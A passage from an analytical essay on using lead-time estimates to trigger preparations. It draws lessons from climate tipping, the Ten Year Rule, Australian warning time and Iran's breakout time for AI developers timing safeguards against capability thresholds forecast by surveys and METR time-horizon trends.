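In theory, a system that is losing stability recovers more and more slowly from disturbances. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen looked for that slowing in historical sea-surface temperatures, which they used as a stand-in for the circulation, and extrapolated the trend to the point where the circulation would become unstable. The inverse-rate method also extends a trend to a critical point, but volcanologists can compare it with many eruptions, whereas nobody has measured a collapse of this circulation.

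Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argue that no such date is reliable, even if the circulation does have a tipping point and is approaching it. The extrapolation depends on modelling assumptions that may not hold in future, and a single temperature record may not represent the whole circulation. Scientists also have far more measurements from recent decades than from the nineteenth century, and the way they fill the gaps can affect the apparent trend.

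A lead-time trigger can still work when the range of dates is wide. If a response took 20 years, a planner who trusted the 2023 range could use its early end and start immediately. Ben-Yami and colleagues' criticism is a more serious problem for the trigger, because if the range leaves out major sources of error, its early end isn't a reliable low percentile either. They still want governments to cut emissions because each increment of warming makes tipping more likely, an argument based on rising probability rather than an estimated date.

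### What the successes have in common

The rules with the best records start from direct measurements, such as a storm's position or a tide's height. Planners also know what level is dangerous, and the people who must respond have had practice. On the Thames, the walls have a definite height, and over the five years to 2021, forecasts for almost every high tide were accurate to within 20 centimetres. Operators had closed the Thames Barrier nearly 200 times by then.

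Volcanologists often have good measurements, but no dependable threshold for telling unrest that leads to an eruption from unrest that dies away. For the Atlantic circulation, even the measurements are indirect. AI developers have plenty of test scores, but not for the abilities that worry them most, which they can't safely test. They can choose a measurable substitute in advance, as the Thames planners did with their wall heights, but it will protect them only if it closely tracks the real danger.

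AI also differs from all these hazards in ways that affect the lead time itself. A human adversary might hide their approach, unlike a storm. But an AI developer can slow its own work, though not its rivals', when the lead time is too short, while a county can't slow a hurricane to finish an evacuation.

Practice is the easiest of these advantages for a developer to copy. A company that has already built top-level security could switch it on once for a model that doesn't yet need it, and time the work to see whether it meets Thiergart and colleagues' six-month target.

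## How have defence and nuclear planners used warning time?

Defence planners also compare the time left with the time they need to prepare, but they face another government, which can hide its preparations, change its plans or bargain over them. The people making the estimates may also have an interest in the answer, since a defence ministry gets a bigger budget if war looks close and a finance minister saves money if it looks distant. AI developers are more like the finance minister, because a long lead time lets them put off expensive safeguards.

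### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, the British Cabinet told the armed services to plan their spending on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. This assumption became known as the Ten Year Rule. Ministers were trying to balance the budget, and the rule helped the Chancellor of the Exchequer refuse requests for money.

The assumption would have expired in August 1929 if nobody had renewed it. But in 1928, when Winston Churchill was Chancellor, the government made it a standing assumption, with the ten years restarting every year, so the assumed lead time could no longer shrink. Suppose a country needs five years to rearm and allows three more for error. Under the basic rule, it should start rearming when the estimated lead time falls to eight years, but an estimate that stays at ten would never trigger this.

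The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan attacked Manchuria and Shanghai and the service chiefs complained of serious deficiencies. Gibbs gives that date in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, but the historian Stephen Roskill, quoted by the Lowy Institute, wrote that the rule was "quietly allowed to lapse" in November 1933. Britain went to war in September 1939, so readers can check the rule's assumption against what happened.

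| Date | Event | Assumed time without a great war | Actual time until war |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1919 | Cabinet adopts the rule | 10 years | 20 years |
| Mid-1928 | Government makes the rule self-renewing | 10 years | 11 years |
| March 1932 | Cabinet drops the rule | 10 years, until then | 7½ years |
| July 1934 | Cabinet finishes considering the first rearmament programme | none | 5 years |

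The assumption therefore became wrong in September 1929, two and a half years before the rule ended. From 1934 the service chiefs planned to be ready for war by 1939, which implies a response time of about five years. By that measure, Britain still had two and a half years to spare when the rule ended, but ministers took nearly all of that time to settle on a programme. The Political Quarterly likewise describes the government giving up the assumption and then delaying rearmament.

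Once rearmament began, British defence spending rose quickly, from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* calls this the largest peacetime increase in British economic history. Yet Gibbs records that in April 1939 officials still expected gun production for the Army to fall short, so five years was probably too low an estimate.

Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the rule. Aspects of History's *The Decline of the British Army Between the Wars* lists the rule among the causes of the Army's decline, along with the loss of experienced soldiers and the failure to record why the Army had succeeded in 1918. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, argues that the rule's effect was modest even in the 1920s, and that Churchill can't be held responsible for its effects after he left office in 1929.

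The timing partly supports Bell. Army spending fell by about nine-tenths between 1918–19 and 1921–22, but much of that would have happened without the rule because the war was over. Spending also stayed low for two years after the rule ended, which suggests that the economic crisis and politics were also holding it down. But a decade of small orders may have left Britain with fewer arms factories and trained workers. If so, the rule did its damage by lengthening the response time, which comparing dates doesn't show.

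Even on Bell's view, the rule no longer served as a warning by 1928, because it stayed in force without anyone making a new estimate. An AI company could make the same mistake by copying "at least two years away" from one annual review into the next.

### Australia's ten years of warning

For most of the half-century before 2020, Australian planners also assumed they would have ten years' warning of a major attack. They had better grounds than the British had. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) traces the figure to secret planning documents of the early 1970s. No country in the region then had the ships, aircraft and transportable troops for a sustained assault on Australia. Acquiring them would take many years, and nobody could do it in secret. Australia therefore kept a modest core force and planned to expand it when intelligence showed a threat developing.

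The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* defines strategic warning time as the time an adversary would need to launch a major attack once its intention to do so is clear. Warning time is counted from a decision that the adversary may never make, whereas lead time is counted from today, so these ten years were not a forecast of when war would come. Warning time can properly stay at ten years for decades, as long as analysts keep checking that nobody could attack sooner.

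Warning time can still be compared with response time. If Australia needed eight years to expand its forces and an attacker needed ten, Australia could wait for signs of hostile intent, provided it noticed them and acted within two years. If the attacker needed only five, Australia would have to start before any signs appeared. A regulator asking how quickly an AI company could reach a threshold, if it chose to try, would be estimating warning time in this sense.

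As late as 2016, a government white paper implied that a major attack was unlikely for 20 years. Four years later the government abandoned the ten-year assumption because other countries in the region, above all China, had acquired forces they could deploy quickly over long distances. Once an adversary has the forces, the warning has to come from its intentions, which change faster than a navy can be built and are much harder to observe than military forces.

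In the 2020 update, Australia's Department of Defence called high-intensity conflict in the region "still unlikely", though less remote than before. The Australian Government's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023) describes an invasion as only a remote possibility, but calls for urgent action because the warning time has gone. This is about as close as national policy has come to acting on lead time instead of probability.

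The 2020 plan therefore put about A$270 billion into military equipment and facilities over ten years, compared with A$195 billion in the 2016 plan for an earlier decade. It prioritised long-range weapons, cyber capabilities and munitions supplies. Smith and Houston, who led the 2023 review, backed the purchase of nuclear-powered submarines and called for immediate work on northern bases. They also wanted the military to buy adequate equipment quickly rather than wait for perfect equipment.

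But they found that since the 2020 update, ministers had announced more than A$42 billion of extra defence spending over the decade without adding anything to the budget. In 2024, Dibb and Brabin-Smith complained in The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention* that "little is being done yet" to make the forces readier. In 2026 the government added A$53 billion over ten years, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 NDS Overview factsheet*. Chris Barrie, a former head of the armed forces, told the news agency AAP that the new strategy focused on the immediate future and played down bigger threats later on (*Defence strategy downplaying larger threat*, 2026).

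The shorter estimate clearly helped to justify this spending, but it is harder to show that it caused the increase. Ministers were also reacting to China's behaviour and to their American ally's weaker position, and the department that announced the loss of warning time also stood to receive the money. The government has not published a new estimate. The 2023 review replaced the ten years with three planning periods (2023 to 2025, 2026 to 2030, and 2031 onwards), but these don't specify how much warning Australia now expects. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a given weapon would arrive in time, or what evidence would justify relaxing preparations again.

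### Iran's breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb, if it decided to. Like Australia's warning time, it is counted from a decision. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the usual benchmark for one bomb as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

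Engineers enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Fuel for power stations typically contains less than 5 percent, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. About nine-tenths of the work of getting to 90 percent is done by the time uranium reaches 20 percent. Suppose the whole job takes 100 units of work and a country's centrifuges can do 8 units a month. Breakout would take twelve and a half months from scratch, but about five weeks from a large enough stock at 20 percent.

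Negotiators who wanted a longer breakout time therefore had to limit both the centrifuges and the stock. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six world powers agreed in 2015, allowed Iran to enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to 3.67 percent. Together these limits were meant to hold breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, long enough for other governments to notice an attempt and respond. The negotiators in effect reversed the basic rule. They chose a response time and constrained Iran's programme to match it, rather than waiting for the time left to fall to the response time. A speed limit on AI development would work similarly.

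| Date | Estimated breakout time | State of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2 to 3 months | over 10,000 centrifuges running, about 200 kg of gas at 20 percent |
| Under the 2015 deal | about 12 months | 5,060 centrifuges, up to 300 kg at 3.67 percent |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | over 6,100 centrifuges plus several hundred advanced ones, 1,088 kg at 2 to 4.5 percent |
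| March 2022 | as little as 1 week | enrichment to 60 percent under way since April 2021 |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week | enough material, if enriched further, for several bombs |

The last two estimates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The decline began after President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and Iran started exceeding its limits the following year. Iran told inspectors about each step in advance and could have reversed it, which the Arms Control Association took as a sign that Iran was pressing for sanctions relief rather than rushing to build a bomb. Unlike a storm, Iran could shorten the warning time deliberately to win concessions. A fall in the estimate was evidence of Iran's capability, but by 2020 it was a poor guide to its intentions.

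American officials estimated that even if Iran returned to the deal, its breakout time would stay below a year because its engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. Shipping uranium abroad would not remove that knowledge. CSIS, a Washington think tank, raises the same concern in *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*.

### What the breakout estimate leaves out

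Besides producing enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb, engineers have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, surround it with precisely timed explosives and, for a usable weapon, fit the bomb to a missile. When the 2015 talks ended, American intelligence agencies thought these other steps would take Iran about a year and that it could do them while it was enriching the uranium.

Iran would have needed about a year to build a weapon both before the deal and under it, because everything other than producing the uranium took a year and could be done at the same time. The deal lengthened uranium production, the part inspectors could see, from two or three months to a year. Weapon design is easy to hide, and if Iran had already finished it in secret, enrichment would have been the only warning left.

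The estimate covered only Iran's declared plants, although the Congressional Research Service notes that American officials had thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. It therefore measured the route that was easiest to calculate. This was useful for negotiating limits on centrifuges, but it did not fully show how soon Iran could have a weapon.

People who want a different estimate of warning time can choose a different definition of nuclear capability. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, a 2026 study of Iran, treats a country's underlying capacity to build the bomb as a spectrum of technologies and skills, with no agreed starting point. By early 2025, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts thought Iran needed one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver. Mossad, Israel's intelligence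 agency, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. The two governments largely agreed about the uranium. A government that needed a month to respond would have been too late by the Israeli estimate, but could have waited at least two more months by the American one.

People could dispute AI thresholds in the same way, because "able to help make a biological weapon" could mean advising on one difficult step or guiding someone through the whole process.

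The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a leaked early American assessment found the centrifuges largely intact and judged that the attack had set Iran back only months. The White House said the sites had been obliterated. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report from May 2026, gives a later intelligence estimate that Iran would have needed three to six months to produce the uranium and build a bomb before the strikes, and about nine months to a year afterwards. A second bombing campaign, begun in February 2026 and aimed mainly at conventional forces, had not changed that estimate.

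The strikes therefore added about six months, but they also removed much of the evidence on which any estimate depends. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and can't verify what has happened to the uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency said it did not know exactly where another site at Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material.

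The official figure could be wrong in either direction. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, which may have set the programme back further than the figure implies, while a secret enrichment plant would mean it had been set back less. In October 2026, the Congressional Research Service called the current state of the programme unclear.

### Estimates without an agreed response

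In March 2022, the United States was negotiating with Iran, whose breakout time was estimated at about a week. The estimate was almost the same in May 2025, a month before the United States bombed Iran. It had not crossed any threshold in between, so it can't explain the change of policy. The Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 that focusing on breakout creates the impression that others must stop a country before it has enough uranium, which can be used to justify military action. But people had also used the same short estimate to argue for returning to the nuclear deal.

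The 2015 deal specified what Iran had to do to keep estimated breakout time at a year, but not what other governments would do if it fell to six months or one month. People who disagreed about whether a year was enough were partly disagreeing about whether governments would use the time. The Lexington Institute's *The Ten Year Rule And Nuclear Negotiations With Iran*, an opinion piece, makes the comparison with Britain, whose leaders had been confident that they would have enough warning and the will to respond.

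A secret Australian planning document from 1983, quoted by Dibb and Brabin-Smith, acknowledged that the country's defence relied on the government acting when the warning came, and that this was "not without risks". They also cite the political scientist Richard Betts, who studied surprise attacks and concluded that somebody has usually raised the alarm, and that the failure is more often that leaders don't believe the warning or don't react quickly enough. Betts explains that leaders often fear, sometimes with good reason, that mobilising will make a crisis worse.

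The heads of an AI company might hesitate for similar reasons. Announcing that a dangerous capability is a year away could alarm customers or spur rivals, and the estimate may be wrong. The hesitation would matter less if the company had already chosen and budgeted for its first step. For instance, when the lead time fell to 18 months, its security team could order the hardware without asking for approval again.

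## How good are expert forecasts of when AI will reach a threshold?

In forecasts that can be checked, forecasters have usually expected AI abilities later than they arrived. Their predictions were a few months too late on familiar benchmarks a year ahead, and more than five years too late on a test of virology skill. But the record is short, and some forecasts overestimated AI. One of these was about how much AI helps amateurs in a laboratory, which is close to what a biological capability threshold is meant to capture.

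### Surveys and Metaculus

Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers form the longest series. The table gives the dates by which the researchers' combined forecasts put a 50 percent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Combined date | Lead time | Excess shortening since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 1 year |
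| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 13 years |

The date for automating every occupation moved even further between the last two surveys, from 2164 to 2116, or 48 years of excess shortening. ChatGPT came out between those surveys, so researchers had an obvious reason to revise. But language models had also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, and the dates hardly reflect it. That looks like the slow reaction Nordhaus found among economic forecasters. Part of the jump may also come from a change in respondents, since the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals and the 2022 survey only two. Nobody can check the accuracy of any of these dates yet.

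Metaculus forecasters can revise their forecasts at any time, so their combined estimate should react faster. If the rate of revision Leong recorded in March 2023 held throughout the previous year, the estimated date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2049 to 2033 and the lead time fell from 27 years to 10. One year of that 17-year drop was time passing, and the other 16 were excess shortening.

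The Metaculus date then moved later during 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*. The post also warns that a group's estimate can move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. This is a particular risk on Metaculus, which anyone can join.

### The tournament's first results

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to AI developments that later occurred.

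| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. But the outcomes aren't independent, because faster general progress raises every score, so it is fairer to count this as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones.

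The olympiad result also makes forecasters look a little worse than they are. A question about when a milestone will be reached resolves early only if the milestone is reached early, so the first of these questions to resolve tend to be those where forecasters predicted too late a date. The three benchmark questions avoid this bias because forecasters predicted the score by a fixed date.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So a developer can't correct AI forecasts by assuming that forecasters always underestimate new technology.

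Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which gave the rule an advantage. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show that the group could beat the rule. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, so a developer can't settle arguments about that risk by hiring whoever scored best on the short-run questions.

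### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute also studied forecasts of an ability much closer to the thresholds that companies use. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting complicated laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the test, expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

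*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent expected AI to reach this standard after 2030. The institute then helped run the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

Much of that error was probably in judging what models could already do. The test was new, so respondents may have had little idea how well existing models did on it. A developer could and should run the test before asking anyone for a date, because skill at forecasting can't make up for a wrong estimate of current performance.

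A probability trigger would have suffered from the same mistake. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. Most respondents thought this was years away, so they presumably assumed, when giving the 0.3 percent figure, that it probably wouldn't have happened by 2028, the year they were asked about. A company relying on that figure, with a risk threshold of 1 percent, would have seen no reason to act, although by the experts' own estimate the risk was above the threshold once o3 matched the virologists.

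Forecasters made the opposite error about a trial of practical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. A randomly chosen group of them could use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report what 77 forecasters had expected.

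| Share of novices completing all three tasks | With internet only | With internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two actual results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner, though with only 17 of them the comparison is noisy. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

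A company whose threshold was a score on the troubleshooting test would therefore have had much less time than forecasters thought, while a company whose threshold was practical help to beginners would have had more. Karnofsky's weapons threshold is about practical help, but companies mostly run tests like the troubleshooting one.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters do better over short periods. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly with short careers in AI, predicted how models would perform by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

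| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

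The two largest underestimates can be converted into months by assuming that scores rose at a steady pace. The Cybench score rose by 47 points instead of the expected 27, so it would have passed the forecast level after about seven months, five months early. By the same calculation, the OSWorld score would have passed its forecast level three months early. A six-month margin would have covered both errors.

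The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which is very like a real capability threshold. The median forecast was 30 percent, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether high scores mean that human-level AI is close, so a developer can't decide whose ten-year forecast to use based on one year of accurate predictions.

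### Why current estimates differ by twenty years

The Forecasting Research Institute published its latest long-range forecasts in June 2026. The milestone being forecast is a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

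Those dates assume that AI reaches the threshold before 2100, which the median respondent in both groups thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast reaches a 50 percent chance at roughly its 62nd percentile, because 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The 50th percentile is 2050 and the 75th is 2065, so the date is probably in the late 2050s. The 25th percentile is 2039, so the experts see about a one-in-five chance by then.

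The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a different milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, far sooner. Its November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), says this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions that month, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as now expecting superintelligence by 2030, but also has a section on the many sceptics.

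Some of this gap comes from different definitions. An AI researcher has to master one occupation inside one company, while the institute's system has to master every non-physical occupation and be for sale at a reasonably low price. The institute also dates its milestone by when most of its panel would agree that the system exists, and it doesn't tell panelists to assume that nobody slows AI down.

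But definitions explain only a small part of the gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will match the best human experts in almost any kind of mental work, a milestone about as demanding as the institute's. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median as December 2030. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median about a year and a half earlier, to around the middle of 2029. The institute's experts answered that same spring, and their date was two decades later than Kokotajlo's.

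The disagreement is just as large when both sides use the same measure. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Kokotajlo thought that fully automating a company's coding would require an 80 percent horizon of about a year of human work, and his median date for this was mid-2028. This roughly implies that he expected a horizon hundreds of times longer than the experts' eight hours, and two years sooner.

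Early evidence favours the shorter view. The institute's panel also forecast the longest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Anthropic had been using that model internally since February, so the 1.5-hour record was already out of date when the survey opened.

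### Revisions in both directions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Some newspapers compared the scenario's date with medians the group gave in subsequent updates, and so reported too long a delay. The series below compares only medians. It treats a year on its own as the middle of that year, and its April 2026 dates are approximate.

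| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Excess shortening | Lifland's median for AGI | Excess shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | −1.5 years | 2033 | −2 years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | −0.5 | 2035 | −2 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | −0.5 | January 2035 | +0.5 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | +1.5 | mid-2033 | +1.5 |

Both forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, with good reason. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. These forecasters had therefore expected progress too soon, unlike most of the others, who expected it too late.

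Some of the revisions had little to do with AI itself. Lifland's July 2025 change came partly from correcting errors in the group's model, and his November change came from early results of a new model. By contrast, the April 2026 revision followed faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of newly released models. People using a trigger based on excess shortening can't tell these two kinds of revision apart unless the forecasters publish their reasons.

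The group changed its methods again in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers, and got similar dates from all three. AI Futures Project also clarified that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically possible. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, but others may not have. Their dates moved only slightly earlier, and they became somewhat more confident in their forecasts.

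Less than three months later, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Kokotajlo and his colleagues revised their forecasts much more sharply. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 percent, a lead time of about 28 months. By 10 November, he and his colleagues all expected it in 2027, at most 14 months away. At least a year of that drop was excess shortening.

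### What a trigger would have done

Suppose a company needs 12 months to prepare its safeguards, adds a 6-month margin, and uses one of these medians as its lead time.

| Forecast | Milestone | Lead time | When work becomes due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology survey | matching the best team of virologists | over 5 years | only after o3 had matched them |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | outperforming professionals in all non-physical occupations | about 24 years | 2048 or 2049 |
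| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | about 28 months | mid-2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | at most 14 months | immediately |

In the virology case, the lead-time trigger would have come no earlier than a trigger based on observed capability, and the safeguards would have been a year late. In the last case, the company would have followed its rule exactly, using the median forecast of someone who expected faster progress than almost anyone. But work begun in November 2026 would finish in November 2027, probably after the capability had arrived.

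A cautious percentile helps only if the forecasters' range is wide enough. Consider a company that needed three years to prepare for AI reaching gold-medal standard and would start once forecasters gave it a 10 percent chance. It would not have started in 2022, because the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent and the experts 8.6 percent. It would have had to wait for them to revise their forecasts, which would have left it less than three years to prepare.

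Revisions that lengthen a forecast can do damage too. Some safeguards, such as protection against a major state, need three and a half years, including the margin. A company that applied the rule mechanically would have started work on one in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was a little over three years away. By August the median was more than four years away, so the company would have stopped work until April 2026, when the lead time was back to about three years, and lost eight months.

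A trigger on excess shortening would have helped in one of these cases. If the company acted whenever the forecast date moved at least three months earlier in a quarter, the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update would have set off the trigger seven months before the basic rule would have. The safeguards would then have been ready by April 2027. But this trigger would have given no warning in the virology case, where forecasts were corrected only when somebody tested the model.

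The trigger would also have gone off after Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, when the estimated date was 24 years away. Most companies would have called that a false alarm. But if a company had started 12 months of work on biological safeguards when the results came out in January 2024, it would have finished three months before o3 was found to match the virologists. That timing would have been partly luck, because the survey asked about machines doing every human task, not about virology.

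## Can capability trends show how much time is left?

Individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, so a developer might extend the trend in AI capabilities instead of using a panel of forecasters. The calculation is easy, but it is harder to decide what level of capability counts as dangerous and to find a measure that still works near that level.

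### From doublings to months

Time horizons suit this method because they have grown roughly exponentially. Let h be the current horizon, H the horizon at the capability threshold, and τ the doubling time. The lead time is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each one takes:

L = τ × log₂(H / h).

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do a month of human work, or 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4, times to reach that level. If the dangerous level is a work year of 2,000 hours, it would have to double about 7 times.

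| Threshold | Doublings needed | Lead time if τ is 7 months | If τ is 4 months | If τ is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 13.5 months | 10 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 21 months |

These lead times are illustrations rather than forecasts. No company has adopted either threshold, and newer models have probably passed 16 hours. But the table shows that uncertainty about the threshold matters as much as uncertainty about the doubling time. Moving the threshold from a month to a year roughly doubles the lead time, and lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven multiplies it by 1.75.

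A developer that needs 18 months, including its margin, would start work immediately if it assumed the lower threshold and the four-month doubling time, but could wait another 31 months if it assumed the higher threshold and the seven-month doubling time. If it gave equal weight to the four combinations of threshold and doubling time, it would estimate a 25 percent chance of arrival within 18 months, enough to activate a 10 percent trigger immediately.

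The time left also depends on the required success rate. Mythos Preview's horizon was 3.1 hours at 80 percent success. Getting from there to 167 hours takes 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling, compared with 13.5 months at 50 percent success. An attacker who can check the result and try again may need only the 50 percent rate.

### Where the doubling time comes from

To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to show how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The agent's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI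 Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The newsletter Understanding AI compares GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks that take around three hours. That is a 5,400-fold increase, or 12.4 doublings. OpenAI released them about six and a half years apart, so each doubling took a little over six months on average.

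Recent growth has been faster than the average. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised test suite, reports a new estimate of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to three raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to 16-fold.

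The post predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had sped up progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. Once that stage takes up a sizeable fraction of their computing power, they can't keep expanding it as fast. Some readers thought they already saw the slowdown in the 80 percent horizons, though not in the 50 percent ones.

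### Testing for acceleration

A curve that bends upwards often fits past data better than a straight line simply because it is more flexible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it.

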